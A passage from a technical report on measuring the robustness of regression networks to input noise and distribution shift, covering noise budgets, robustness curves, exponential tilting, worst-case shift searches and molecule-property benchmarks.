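Prakash R and colleagues, who work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, developed such a measure. They call the noise scale a budget and give it as a percentage of each feature's standard deviation, so a 5 per cent budget means σ = 0.05. For example i, feature j and draw k, the perturbation is

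Δxᵢₖⱼ = σ × sⱼ × εᵢₖⱼ

Here sⱼ is the feature's standard deviation and ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An optional step clips values outside the range of the original data to its minimum or maximum.

The values of ε for different features can be independent or have the same correlations as the features. For example, if unemployment tends to fall when inflation rises, correlated noise usually moves the two in opposite directions. Independent noise often raises both and, at a large budget, creates combinations that never occur in the data.

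Correlation can raise or lower the volatility. If a model has slopes g₁ and g₂ for two features, and their noise has correlation ρ, the variance of its output is

σ²(g₁² + g₂² + 2ρg₁g₂)

for features with a standard deviation of 1. With equal slopes and ρ = 0.9, the typical change in output is 38 per cent larger than with independent noise. If the slopes are equal in size but opposite in sign, it is 68 per cent smaller.

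The researchers also propose adaptive noise, which is smaller where the data are dense. Suppose most customers owe less than $1,000, but a few owe so much that the standard deviation is $20,000. A 5 per cent budget then adds noise of $1,000 to every bill, which is small for the largest debtors but more than most customers owe. To avoid this, the method divides each feature's values into bins that hold equal numbers of examples, measures the spread within each bin, and smooths the result across neighbouring bins. It then adds less noise to examples in bins where the spread is small.

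Written as a formula, with ŷᵢ for the original output on example i, ŷᵢₖ for the output after draw k, K draws and n examples, their volatility measure is

rPPVᵢ = √[(1/K) Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)²]

ArPPV = (1/n) Σᵢ rPPVᵢ

ArPPV stands for average root perturbed prediction volatility. Taking the root before averaging gives less weight to a few very unstable examples than taking it afterward. If half the outputs do not move and half move by 2, ArPPV is 1, while the root mean square over all the examples is 1.41.

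Prakash R and colleagues tested three models that predict whether a credit card customer in Taiwan will default, from features such as the credit limit and six months of bills and payments. For the results below, the researchers perturbed the numeric features 100 times at a 5 per cent budget, with extra noise on the whole-number features. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC) on unperturbed test data. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid.

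| Model | ArPPV, correlated noise | ArPPV, independent noise | ArPPV, adaptive correlated noise | ArPPV, adaptive independent noise | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.422 | 0.378 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.745 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.456 | 0.159 | 0.152 | 0.778 |
| Neural network | 0.499 | 0.426 | 0.149 | 0.139 | 0.765 |

Correlated noise raised volatility by 12 to 17 per cent. The researchers think this happens because the monthly bills are highly correlated and the models rely on all of them, so the effects add up when the noise moves the bills together. Adaptive noise cut volatility by at least two thirds at the same nominal budget. Readers therefore can't learn much from a budget of 5 per cent without knowing how the noise was scaled.

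The models rank in the same order in all four columns, but that order depends on which features receive noise. When the researchers also changed categories such as education and marital status, the neural network became the most volatile because it relied more on those features. They limited these changes to combinations of categories found in the training data and to categories with similar default rates.

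The linear model, which would have been chosen on ArPPV alone, was the most stable but the least accurate. The boosted trees had the best AUC on both clean and perturbed data, so Prakash R and colleagues preferred them to the other two models despite their higher volatility.

The target in this test is binary, so the results are only indirect evidence about regression networks. The outputs may also be log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of payment), because an average change of 0.4 would be very large for a predicted probability. Since the scale is uncertain, the average changes can be used to rank the three models but not to tell how far a customer's predicted risk would move.

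The values for individual examples can help locate a problem. At a 2 per cent budget, Prakash R and colleagues took the tenth of customers for whom the boosted trees were most volatile and perturbed one feature at a time. Much of the volatility came from the amount of a single monthly bill. As that bill increased, the trees' predicted risk rose and fell repeatedly, while the neural network's predictions followed a similar overall pattern but a smoother curve. Repeated reversals over small changes are probably overfitting, whereas a steep slope in one direction could have been a correct response to the bill.

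### Why some researchers test only small noise

Prakash R and colleagues argue that all robustness tests should use small budgets, because a good model should respond to a large change in an important input. Their argument holds if a perturbed record represents a customer whose bill really is larger. But if it represents a recording error, the customer's risk has not changed, so the model's output should not change either, however large the error.

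Volatility cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the target. Measuring error against an unchanged target assumes the second case, so an error sweep can sensibly extend to large σ if the real inputs could be that noisy. At σ = 1, half the variance of each recorded feature is noise. Few working sensors are that noisy, but sweeping that far can show how a network fails.

### A high percentile of the error

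Levene and Harris sweep the whole range from σ = 0 to σ = 1, in steps of 0.01, and measure error. Instead of the average over noise draws, they use a high percentile. A network is θ-robust at noise scale σ and significance level α if its MSE under noise is at most θ with probability at least 1 − α. Their measure is the smallest such θ:

ρ(σ, α) = min θ such that P(MSE under noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, ρ is the 95th percentile of the MSE over noise draws, and a smaller value means a more robust network. The estimate of ρ comes from simulation and requires only the network's outputs, so the method works for any deterministic model.

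The percentile applies to the average error over a whole test set and does not limit the error on any one example. For the cooling unit, with noise of 1 °C and a test set of 1,000 readings, the 95th percentile of the MSE is 0.17 kW², only slightly above the mean of 0.16. But many individual readings have a squared error above 0.17, and one in twenty has a squared error above 0.61.

The percentile also depends on the size of the test set. For the same network and noise, it rises from 0.17 to 0.23 when the test set has 31 readings instead of 1,000, because an average over fewer errors varies more. Levene and Harris use test sets of very different sizes, which may explain part of the difference between their curves.

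### Five networks and their curves

Levene and Harris trained one network on each of five data sets. Two are regression networks with a single input. One is the cancer mortality network described earlier, whose input is the year, and the other predicts flu vaccination rates from an ordered index. The remaining three are classifiers, which detect heart disease from clinical records, detect breast cancer from measurements of cell nuclei, and recognise MNIST handwritten digits. For the classifiers, they replace the MSE with a version of the Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. This score is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a fully confident wrong one.

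The sweep adds noise only to numeric features and rounds the results for features that take whole values. For networks with several numeric features, it also varies p, the probability that any given value receives noise, using 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Changing p, the probability that a value receives noise, partly amounts to changing the noise scale. Small noise adds error in proportion to its variance, and adding it with probability p multiplies the average variance by p, so the σ at which the error doubles should be proportional to 1/√p. The breast cancer network follows this rule closely. Its error doubles at σ = 0.303 when p = 1, which implies 0.606 for p = 0.25, and the reported figure is 0.605. For the MNIST network, the σ of 0.153 at p = 1 implies 0.305 for p = 0.25, but the reported figure is 0.465. With noise on only a quarter of the pixels, that network's error doubled at more than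 twice the noise variance, averaged over all pixels, that doubled it when every pixel was noisy.

To draw a robustness curve, Levene and Harris divide ρ by the baseline error and plot the result against σ. They then fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that researchers often use to describe growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

The curve rises from a lower level d to an upper level a. It rises fastest at σ = c, and b sets how steep the rise is. Levene and Harris interpret its shape as three phases, in which error grows slowly while the network is roughly linear over the range of the noise, then quickly, and then levels off once the noise has obscured the useful information.

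R² is above 0.99 for every fitted curve, but it depends mainly on the large values, and some fits are poor near zero noise. The ratio should be 1 at σ = 0, but the fitted curve starts at 1.25 for cancer deaths and at 0.63 for MNIST with noise on every pixel. This matters because users of such a curve often care most about the start of the rise.

Levene and Harris mark two possible limits for acceptable noise on the fitted error curve. One is the knee, the point of greatest curvature before the curve's steepest rise. The other is the σ at which the curve reaches twice the baseline error. They recommend the doubling point for the regression networks and the knee for the classifiers.

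The knee depends on the curve's shape, so it can fall at almost any level of error. For the cancer mortality network, it is at σ = 0.408, where the error is 17.6 times the baseline. The knee is also unreliable for the classifiers. When every value is noisy, the breast cancer network's knee is at σ = 0. Using that as the limit would rule out any noise, although the error does not double until σ = 0.303. The doubling point has the same meaning for every network, but whether twice the baseline error is acceptable depends on the use.

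### Does the robustness index rank the networks correctly?

Levene and Harris also use the curves to rank the networks. They subtract d from each fitted curve and divide by a − d, so that every curve rises between 0 and 1. For each pair of networks, they find the fraction of the range from σ = 0 to σ = 1 over which one network's rescaled curve is below the other's. A network's robustness index is the average of these fractions over its four comparisons. An index of 1 means that the network's rescaled curve is below all the others throughout the range.

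The table compares this index with the size of the errors when all the numeric features are noisy. The figures in the last column come from setting σ = 1 in the fitted curves.

| Network | Robustness index | Baseline error | σ at which error doubles | Error at σ = 1, as a multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer mortality | 0.987 | 10.19 | 0.055 | 94 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.663 | 12.82 | 0.073 | 52 |
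| Breast cancer | 0.404 | 0.0203 | 0.303 | 5.2 |
| Heart disease | 0.276 | 0.1059 | does not double | 1.9 |
| MNIST digits | 0.171 | 0.0137 | 0.153 | 29 |

The cancer mortality network is the most robust of the five by the index but the least robust by either measure of how much its error grows. The heart disease network ranks fourth by the index, but its error never doubles, even at σ = 1.

The contradiction arises because the rescaling removes the height of the curves. The cancer mortality network's fitted curve levels off at 242 times the baseline and rises fastest at σ = 0.97, so over most of the tested range it has completed only a small part of its rise, though even that part is a large increase in error. The heart disease network's curve completes most of its rise within the range, but levels off at only 2.2 times the baseline. The index therefore measures how late a network's error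 approaches its own maximum, and it should not guide a choice between networks because a very large maximum can produce a high index.

Error growth relative to the baseline is a better measure, but it penalizes networks with low baseline errors. Suppose noise adds 0.16 kW² to the errors of two networks. The first network's error doubles from 0.16 to 0.32, while the second's increases from 0.01 to 0.17, which is 17 times as large. The second network is still more accurate under noise.

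The same effect largely explains the heights of the three classifiers' curves. A classifier that gives every class the same probability has a Brier score of 0.25 with two classes and 0.45 with ten. Dividing these scores by each network's baseline error gives 2.4 for heart disease, 12 for breast cancer and 33 for MNIST. The upper levels of the fitted curves are close to these values, at 2.2, 10 and 31. Under heavy noise, then, each network's score approaches that of a classifier that gives every class equal probability. The ratio is small for heart disease mainly because that network was the least accurate of the three on clean data.

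The heart disease network also had an easier test. Of its 28 inputs, 19 are encoded categories, which Levene and Harris left unchanged even at σ = 1. The other networks had only numeric inputs.

The two regression results need even more caution. The flu and cancer datasets each have only 31 points and no separate test set, so the baseline errors are probably too low, which makes every ratio too high. Levene and Harris describe both tests as proof of concept.

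It is also unclear what the noise represents in these two tests. The cancer data run from 1990 to 2020, so the standard deviation of the year is about nine years, and the prediction error doubles when the date is wrong by roughly six months. The true doubling point may be somewhat higher, because the fitted curve starts too high. At σ = 1 the date is typically wrong by nine years, which is implausible for a recorded date. The flu data are the 2020 vaccination rates of 31 countries. Noise on the index moves a prediction towards another place in the list, which is not an error any instrument makes. The curves show how steeply each fitted function varies, but they are weak evidence about how regression networks handle noisy sensor readings.

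### What a report of a noise sweep must state

A report must give enough detail for another engineer to repeat the sweep and judge whether the noise resembles that of the real inputs. For the cooling unit, it might state that the engineers trained five networks from different seeds, without added noise, and tested them on the same 1,000 held-out readings. They added independent Gaussian noise to the recorded temperature, did not clip or round the result, and kept the true power draw as the target. They raised σ from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.02, with σ = 1 equal to 5 °C, and made 100 draws at each step.

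The engineers should report the baseline MSE and, at each σ, the MSE in kW² and its ratio to the baseline. They should report the spread over draws separately from the spread over the five networks, and state whether any percentile refers to the average error of a test set or to the errors on single readings. If they fit a curve, they should also publish the measured points, especially those near zero.

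## How is the strength of a biased shift set and swept?

An engineer can specify zero-mean noise with a single number, σ, after choosing its shape and scaling it to each feature. A biased shift takes more numbers because it also has a direction. With 20 features, an engineer needs 20 numbers just to state how far each average moves, and the features' spreads and correlations may change too. A sweep therefore follows one chosen path through many possible changes, and the shift strength δ is the distance along that path.

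The choice of path also determines whether the correct targets are available. For example, to simulate hotter days, the engineer has to know how much power the cooling unit would draw on those days.

### Adding an offset to the inputs

The simplest method adds a constant to each input. If sⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j and vⱼ is its chosen direction, the new value is

xⱼ + δ × sⱼ × vⱼ

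To shift only the outdoor temperature, the engineer sets its v to 1 and every other v to 0, then raises δ in steps from zero. Negative values need a separate test, because a network may handle readings that are too high but fail on ones that are too low. The offset isn't random, so each step needs only one run. Every test example stays in use, however large δ becomes.

The recorded targets are correct if the offset represents sensor bias but wrong if it represents covariate shift. Suppose an engineer simulates a heat wave by adding 5 °C to every temperature and keeps the old power readings as targets. The cooling unit's network then appears to have an MSE of 4 kW², although it would make no error in a real heat wave.

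Simulating covariate shift with an offset requires knowing the true relation between inputs and targets and recalculating the targets from it, which is usually possible only with synthetic data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) defines a relation between five inputs and a target, fixes a prediction model that captures only part of it, and moves the average input away from zero in steps. It calculates new targets from the defined relation and uses 50,000 simulated draws to find the error at each step.

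Some published curves resemble shift sweeps but measure a different network at each point. *TILT* (2026), for example, plots a regression network's error against the distance between training and test averages in a problem with 4,096 inputs. It keeps the test distribution fixed and moves the training distribution, so the network changes from point to point.

### Resampling the test data

An engineer can keep real examples and their recorded targets by drawing some examples more often than others. Each example gets a weight

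w(x) = exp(γ × u(x))

where u(x) is a chosen score, such as the temperature, and γ sets the strength. At γ = 0 all examples are equally likely. As γ increases, hot days become more common in the test set. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

The weights depend only on the inputs, so the relation between input and target stays the same and the targets remain correct. If the weights also depended on the target, that relation would change. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) studies tilts that depend on both the input and the target.

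Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied tilting to 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input features. They fitted a linear regression and built intervals that should contain the target 90 per cent of the time. Then they drew a quarter of the test examples with replacement, favouring low values of the first feature and high values of the fifth. Across 5,000 random splits, the intervals contained the target 90.2 per cent of the time on ordinary test data and 82.2 per cent on the tilted data.

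If the input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a tilt of exp(γx) moves its mean to γ and does nothing else. Multiplying the two exponentials and completing the square shows why:

exp(−x²/2) × exp(γx) = exp(γ²/2) × exp(−(x − γ)²/2)

The first factor on the right is a constant, and the second has the shape of N(γ, 1), where γ is the shift strength in standard deviations.

When there are several independent features, exponential weights shift the mean of each one separately. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses weights of exp(−x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25x₃ − 0.1x₄) on a regression problem with four such features, which moves their means to −1, 0.5, −0.25 and −0.1.

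### How much of the sample remains

Tilting has a cost, because a few examples come to carry most of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which Tibshirani and colleagues give as

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single example has nearly all the weight. In a large sample, as *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) notes, the effective share n_eff/n approaches the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. For the Gaussian tilt, the average weight is exp(γ²/2) and the average squared weight is exp(2γ²), so

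n_eff / n ≈ exp(γ²) / exp(2γ²) = exp(−γ²)

Of 1,000 test points, about 368 effectively remain at γ = 1 and 18 at γ = 2. At γ = 3, the formula gives about 0.1.

Shifting more features makes this worse, because the squared shifts add up. A shift of half a standard deviation in one feature leaves 78 per cent of the sample. The same shift in each of 20 independent features leaves a fraction exp(−5), or about 7 points in 1,000.

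If the spread of the losses stayed the same, the shift would make the confidence interval around the measured error exp(γ²/2) times as wide, which is 1.6 times at γ = 1 and 7.4 times at γ = 2. But the losses often grow where the weights do, which widens the interval much more. The table shows this for the constant line fitted to y = x². It gives the line's true MSE after each shift and the margin of a 95 per cent interval (1.96 standard errors) for an estimate from 1,000 reweighted points. One column gives the margin as if the test had n_eff ordinary examples from the shifted distribution, and the other accounts for the link between weight and loss.

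| γ | Effective sample size | True MSE | Margin from effective size | Margin allowing for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 |
| 1 | 368 | 7 | ±2 | ±7 |
| 2 | 18 | 34 | ±30 | ±200 |

At γ = 2 the estimate is useless and usually too low, so the sweep tends to make the network look safer than it is. The largest of 1,000 draws from N(0, 1) is typically about 3.2. In the shifted population, 12 per cent of inputs are above 3.2, and they contribute nearly 60 per cent of the MSE. A typical test set contains none of these inputs, so reweighting cannot recover their losses. An interval calculated from the same sample will also tend to be too narrow, because the missing losses are the largest ones.

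Anyone sweeping a shift by resampling should therefore report the effective sample size at every step and stop while it is still large. Some researchers use the effective sample size to set the strength of the shift. In *JAWS*, Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) adjusted the tilt for each of several regression data sets so that the effective sample size fell from 200 to about 50. For a single Gaussian feature, that drop corresponds to a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations.

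### Mixing populations and ordering data by time or place

Another way to shift real data is to replace part of the test set with examples from a second population. If a share λ comes from population B and the rest from population A, a fixed network has

MSE = (1 − λ) × MSE_A + λ × MSE_B

Suppose a network that predicts power draw has an MSE of 0.2 kW² in offices and 1.0 kW² in hospitals. If a quarter of the examples come from hospitals, the overall MSE is 0.4 kW². The robustness curve is a straight line in the hospital share, so only its two ends need to be measured. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) analyses any number of groups. The harm depends on how much the shares change, how far apart the groups' errors are, and whether the mix moves towards the groups with higher error. A move towards groups with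 lower error reduces the overall error.

Correct targets are available if both populations have them. But the relation between temperature and power may differ between offices and hospitals. If it does, the test combines covariate shift with concept shift, and the plot won't reveal this because the straight line looks the same with or without concept shift.

Engineers can also order real data by date or location and test the network on examples increasingly far from its training set. Every example has a recorded target and the shift is realistic, but they cannot set its strength. A five-year gap may barely change one data set and completely change another, and the relation between inputs and targets may change along with the inputs. The natural shift data sets for regression, which the next section covers, have this weakness.

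### Generating data with a controllable model

*Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) uses an image generator to make realistic pictures with a shift whose strength can be set. The generator, EDM, turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a requested class, such as a cat. The same code and class always give the same picture, and a small change in the code makes a small change in the picture. Friedman and Chowers generate training images from one region of the code space and test images from another, and they define the intensity of the shift as the share of the test region that lies outside the training region.

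Friedman and Chowers shift the generator's input codes between training and test in three ways, for images like those in CIFAR-10 and for ten ImageNet classes. In the "overlap" shift, the training codes come from half of a sphere, and the test codes come from the same half after a rotation. In the "extend" shift, the test codes come from a larger region that includes the training half and extends beyond its edge. In the "truncation" shift, the training codes come from a narrow normal distribution and the test codes from wider ones. They label each image with the class requested from the generator, assuming the image still shows that class. That assumption can fail at high intensity, and they usually left out the widest ImageNet setting because its images had strong artifacts.

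The stated intensity understates some of these shifts. In the overlap shift, a 20° rotation leaves 89 per cent of the half-sphere in common, but the codes are not spread evenly over it. The procedure places each code halfway between a random point on the sphere and a fixed reference point. A code for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and in so many dimensions a random point is nearly always about 90° from the reference, so nearly every code lies about 45° from it. The rotation moves this narrow ring, so the codes that were common before it are rare afterwards. Friedman and Chowers acknowledge that their definition ignores how common each input is and works best when all inputs in a region are about equally likely.

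The classifiers tested were several families of convolutional networks, including ResNet and DenseNet, two newer designs (the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer), and a support vector machine, which is not a neural network. All of them lost accuracy as the intensity increased, even though people could hardly see a difference in the images. Truncation seemed to reduce accuracy the most.

Augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images, raised accuracy on unshifted images and slowed the decline for every network tested, but a drop of around 10 per cent remained. Doubling the number of training images made almost no difference to the robustness of a ResNet. Drawing the ResNet's training images from the whole code space removed the drop completely, so robustness depended on the range of the training data rather than the number of examples.

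Friedman and Chowers also measured each shift by the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to this distance, and less steeply for networks trained with augmentation.

All these tests used classifiers, so the size of the accuracy losses is little guide to regression. Accuracy can't fall below zero, but squared error has no upper limit. The constant line's error under shift grows with the fourth power of δ, so the proportional relation is unlikely to hold for MSE in general. The finding about the range of the data probably does apply to regression, since a million more training points from N(0, 1) would leave the constant line just as wrong at x = 3.

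To adapt the method to regression, the engineer needs a generator or simulator that gives the correct target value along with each input. A small change to the latent code of a cat picture still produces a cat, but such a change may alter a continuous target, such as an object's size or distance.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tested whether generated shifts predict the effects of real ones. It evaluated chest X-ray classifiers on versions of the images generated to look as if they came from another scanner or from patients of the other sex. In 83 per cent of cases, performance changed in the same direction on the generated images as on real shifted data. For combined shifts, the generated and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.95. Engineers can run this check only where they already have real shifted data.

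### Comparing scales of strength

Researchers state the strength of a shift on several scales. The simplest is the number of standard deviations that the mean moves. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new inputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each input has become. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the inputs have to move. The share replaced is the smallest fraction of the old data that one must replace to obtain the new distribution. The scales compare as follows for a shift from N(0, 1) to N(δ, 1).

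| Shift in mean (standard deviations) | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance | Share replaced | Effective share after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 20% | 78% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 38% | 37% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 68% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 87% | 0.01% |

The KL divergence is δ²/2, so it quadruples when the shift doubles. It is mainly useful for predicting when resampling will fail. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, in a fairly general setting, accurate reweighting requires about exp(KL) points. That can still be too few for a stable estimate of squared error. *Importance Sampling* (2015) shows that the effective share is at most exp(−KL), and for the Gaussian tilt it is exp(−2KL).

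The KL divergence is infinite if some new inputs were impossible before, and the share replaced cannot exceed 100 per cent however far the inputs move. The Wasserstein distance keeps growing as the inputs move further, but it depends on the units, so engineers should standardise the features first.

None of these scales measures how much a shift increases the network's error. Suppose a network has two independent standard normal inputs and always outputs 1, while the true relation is y = x₁². Moving the mean of either input by two standard deviations gives a shift of the same size on every scale in the table, but moving the mean of x₁ raises the MSE from 2 to 34, while moving the mean of x₂ leaves it at 2.

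Two shifts of the same input can also have the same Wasserstein distance but produce very different errors. Moving every x₁ value up by one standard deviation gives a distance of 1 and an MSE of 7. Moving a random tenth of the values up by ten standard deviations also gives a distance of 1, but the MSE is about 1,042.

*Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) found a similar mismatch in road traffic data. It tested two forecasting networks, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, with fixed weights on nine shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends, from rush hours to quieter times, and from one group of road sensors to another. In one data set, the shift to weekends had the smallest Wasserstein distance of the three shifts but raised the average absolute error by 29 per cent for Chronos-2 and 8 per cent for TimesFM. The shift to quieter hours had more than twice that distance, but the error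 fell by about a third for both networks.

This is partly because both networks rescale each stretch of recent history by its own mean and standard deviation before forecasting. If the past readings and the values to be forecast all rise by the same amount, the forecast rises by that amount too and the error does not change. The Wasserstein distance, however, equals the full rise.

Another part of the explanation is that quiet roads are easier to forecast. Across the nine shifts, distance and change in error had a correlation of −0.47, which is weak evidence with so few cases. The correlation disappeared (+0.02) when Bishi and colleagues measured each network's advantage over a simple historical average. Distance was therefore a poor guide to harm for these two networks on these roads, but the results don't show that large shifts are harmless.

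### Searching for the worst shift of a given size

The damage a shift does depends heavily on its direction, so a sweep in one direction can miss a damaging shift of the same size in another. Some methods instead search for the most damaging shift of a given size.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, ask the engineer to name which parts of the data-generating process could change, such as the average age of a hospital's patients or how often its doctors order a test. Each possible change has a numerical parameter, and δ is now the vector of these parameters. The method searches for the most harmful δ whose length is at most λ. It needs only data from the original distribution, and the recorded targets remain valid because every shift is equivalent to reweighting that data.

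Estimating the error by reweighting would bring back the problem of small effective samples, so Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation:

error after shift ≈ error before shift + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For a shift in the mean of a Gaussian feature, measured in standard deviations, g is the covariance between the loss and the standardised feature, and H is the covariance between the loss and that standardised feature's square. The engineer can calculate both from losses on the ordinary test set. Standard algorithms then quickly find the δ that maximises the quadratic.

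For the constant line fitted to y = x², g is 0 by symmetry and H is 8, so the approximation is 2 + 4δ². The exact error is 2 + 4δ² + δ⁴, so the approximation gives 6 instead of 7 at δ = 1, and 18 instead of 34 at δ = 2. The method is therefore suited to small shifts.

Thams and colleagues tested the quadratic method on a network that classifies the gender of generated faces. The shifts had 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick. With λ = 2, the shifts found by the method reduced accuracy from 91.2 to 87.4 per cent on average, a drop of 3.8 points. A search using reweighting found shifts that reduced it by only 2.2 points. In one typical case, the shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 5 to 11 per cent and made lipstick less common among young women. It reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. With λ = 8, the average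 drop was 23 per cent.

The search by reweighting also underestimated accuracy under the shifts it selected, giving 82.1 per cent when the actual figure was 88.9. Such a search tends to select shifts whose estimated error is high by chance, and chance affects the estimates most where the effective sample is small.

Worst-subpopulation tests need no list of possible changes. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data and look for the one with the highest average loss. The engineer chooses the attributes that may define a subpopulation, such as age and race, and trains a second model on part of the test data to predict the network's loss from those attributes. The result is roughly the average predicted loss over the share α of the remaining examples where it is highest,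 corrected for the second model's errors. Lowering α from 1 towards 0 moves the test from the ordinary average to the most extreme cases.

Li and colleagues applied the test to regression models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. At α = 5 per cent, the squared error was up to six times the average for all four types of model. A simple linear regression did about as well as the more complex models even for small subpopulations, which is a reason to use it.

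The engineer can also fix the highest acceptable error and find the smallest α that satisfies it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a similar reversal for KL divergence, which finds the smallest shift that pushes the error to a set threshold. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) extends this to shifts that both change the inputs and reweight them. Fixing the error first avoids having to decide in advance how large a shift to allow.

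A worst-subpopulation test can only reweight existing data, and it can raise an example's weight by at most a factor of 1/α. For the constant line, the average loss on the worst 5 per cent of inputs is about 24, but moving the mean by two standard deviations gives an MSE of 34. A heat wave hotter than any in the records could likewise produce a higher loss than the test's worst case.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) also covers inputs outside the data. It gives an upper limit on the error for every covariate shift within a chosen Wasserstein distance, using a computed bound on how steeply the loss can change with the input. The limit is valid under the paper's assumptions but, like the L × W limit, may be very loose.

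### The worst case may never occur

Critics object that the worst shift in a large set is often one that will never occur. Thams and colleagues make this point against worst-subpopulation tests, using the example of a model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. In their example, the worst 20 per cent subpopulations are those in which every healthy patient gets the test and no sick patient does. No hospital orders tests this way, so a high error on these subpopulations is not a reason to reject the model.

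The worst group may also be hard for any model to predict. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the lowest achievable error can differ between groups of patients, and that estimates for small groups are imprecise. A sixfold error for some warfarin patients might mean that the models fit them badly, or that the recorded features do not determine their dose.

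A worst-case search can be useful without predicting which shift will occur. If even the worst error is acceptable, the engineer only needs to know that the set includes the shift that will occur. If the error is unacceptable, the search produces a specific shift, and someone who knows the application can judge whether it is plausible. Thams and colleagues suggest ruling out implausible shifts and searching again, for example by limiting how differently testing rates may change for sick and healthy patients.

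Some evidence also suggests that worst cases help to predict real performance. Li and colleagues compared networks that classify land use in satellite images. On images from 2003 to 2013, two of the networks had the same accuracy, 61 per cent, and the same average loss, but one did better on the worst-subpopulation test. That network was based on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP network's accuracy was 56 per cent and the other's was 53 per cent. In Africa, where the networks did worst, the figures were 38 and 33 per cent. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison of a few classifiers, so it is not strong evidence for regression.

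A worst-case test is most useful when the set of shifts comes from knowledge of the application. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) argues for parameters that operators understand, such as the size of a demand surge during a heat wave or the rate of sensor drift. For the cooling unit, an engineer could search over heat waves of up to 8 °C and sensor offsets of up to 2 °C. Maintenance staff could judge whether those limits are reasonable much more easily than they could judge a KL divergence of 0.5.

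## What have tests of regression networks found?

Levene and Harris's two regression networks were trained on only 31 data points each. Larger tests cover molecules, weather, medical images and the networks that score chatbots' answers. Most hold out one group of data, such as a climate or a country, so they measure error at a single shift rather than across a range of shift strengths. Error rose in nearly every case, by amounts ranging from slight to many times the baseline.

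### Molecules and materials

Chemists use regression networks to look for molecules with exceptional properties, but few such molecules appear in the training data. In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict the properties of these rare molecules. The main tests cover ten properties, such as density and dipole moment, which reflects the separation between a molecule's positive and negative charges. For each property, the researchers held out the molecules with the rarest values, mostly at the two ends of the range. They trained 15 models, most of them neural networks, on the rest and measured baseline error on a random sample of ordinary molecules.

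No model did well on all ten properties. Even the best model's average root mean square error (RMSE) was about three times as high on the held-out molecules as on ordinary ones, which corresponds to an MSE roughly nine times as high.

The held-out molecules lie at both ends of the range, so this is not a covariate shift in the narrow sense used here. But the true relation between molecule and property stays the same, because the targets for each property all come from the same kind of quantum-mechanical calculation. The extra error therefore arises because the models had not learned the relation well enough to extend it to the held-out molecules.

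The table gives the RMSE for two properties, averaged over the models that take each form of input. A 3D input contains the positions of the atoms, a graph lists the bonds between them, and a text string represents the molecule as a line of characters.

| Input | Density, ordinary molecules | Density, held-out molecules | Dipole moment, ordinary molecules | Dipole moment, held-out molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
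| 3D | 0.0121 | 0.0247 | 0.37 | 2.28 |
| Graph | 0.0092 | 0.0551 | 0.55 | 2.30 |
| Text string | 0.0163 | 0.1173 | 0.71 | 2.77 |

The graph models had the lowest baseline error for density, but on the held-out molecules their error was more than twice that of the 3D models. A developer who chose by baseline error would have picked the wrong models for finding unusually dense molecules. For dipole moment, the 3D models' baseline error was about half that of the text models, but most of this advantage disappeared on the held-out molecules.

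Most of the models that did badly grouped the extreme molecules together but could not predict values beyond the training range. Such a network could help a chemist separate dense molecules from ordinary ones, but it would underestimate the density of the densest.

Three of the networks learn to predict parts of molecules' text strings before they learn any property. This pretraining reduced their average baseline RMSE by 12 to 35 per cent but made almost no difference to the RMSE on held-out molecules. Antoniuk and colleagues also pretrained another network on a second property. This improved its predictions for the held-out molecules when the two properties were strongly correlated and made them worse when the correlation was below 0.35. However, this network had already seen the held-out molecules during pretraining.

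Better training settings reduced one network's error on held-out molecules by 60 per cent for density and 23 per cent for heat of formation. The researchers chose these settings based on error on those same molecules, so a developer who has no such molecules to test on would probably get a smaller gain.

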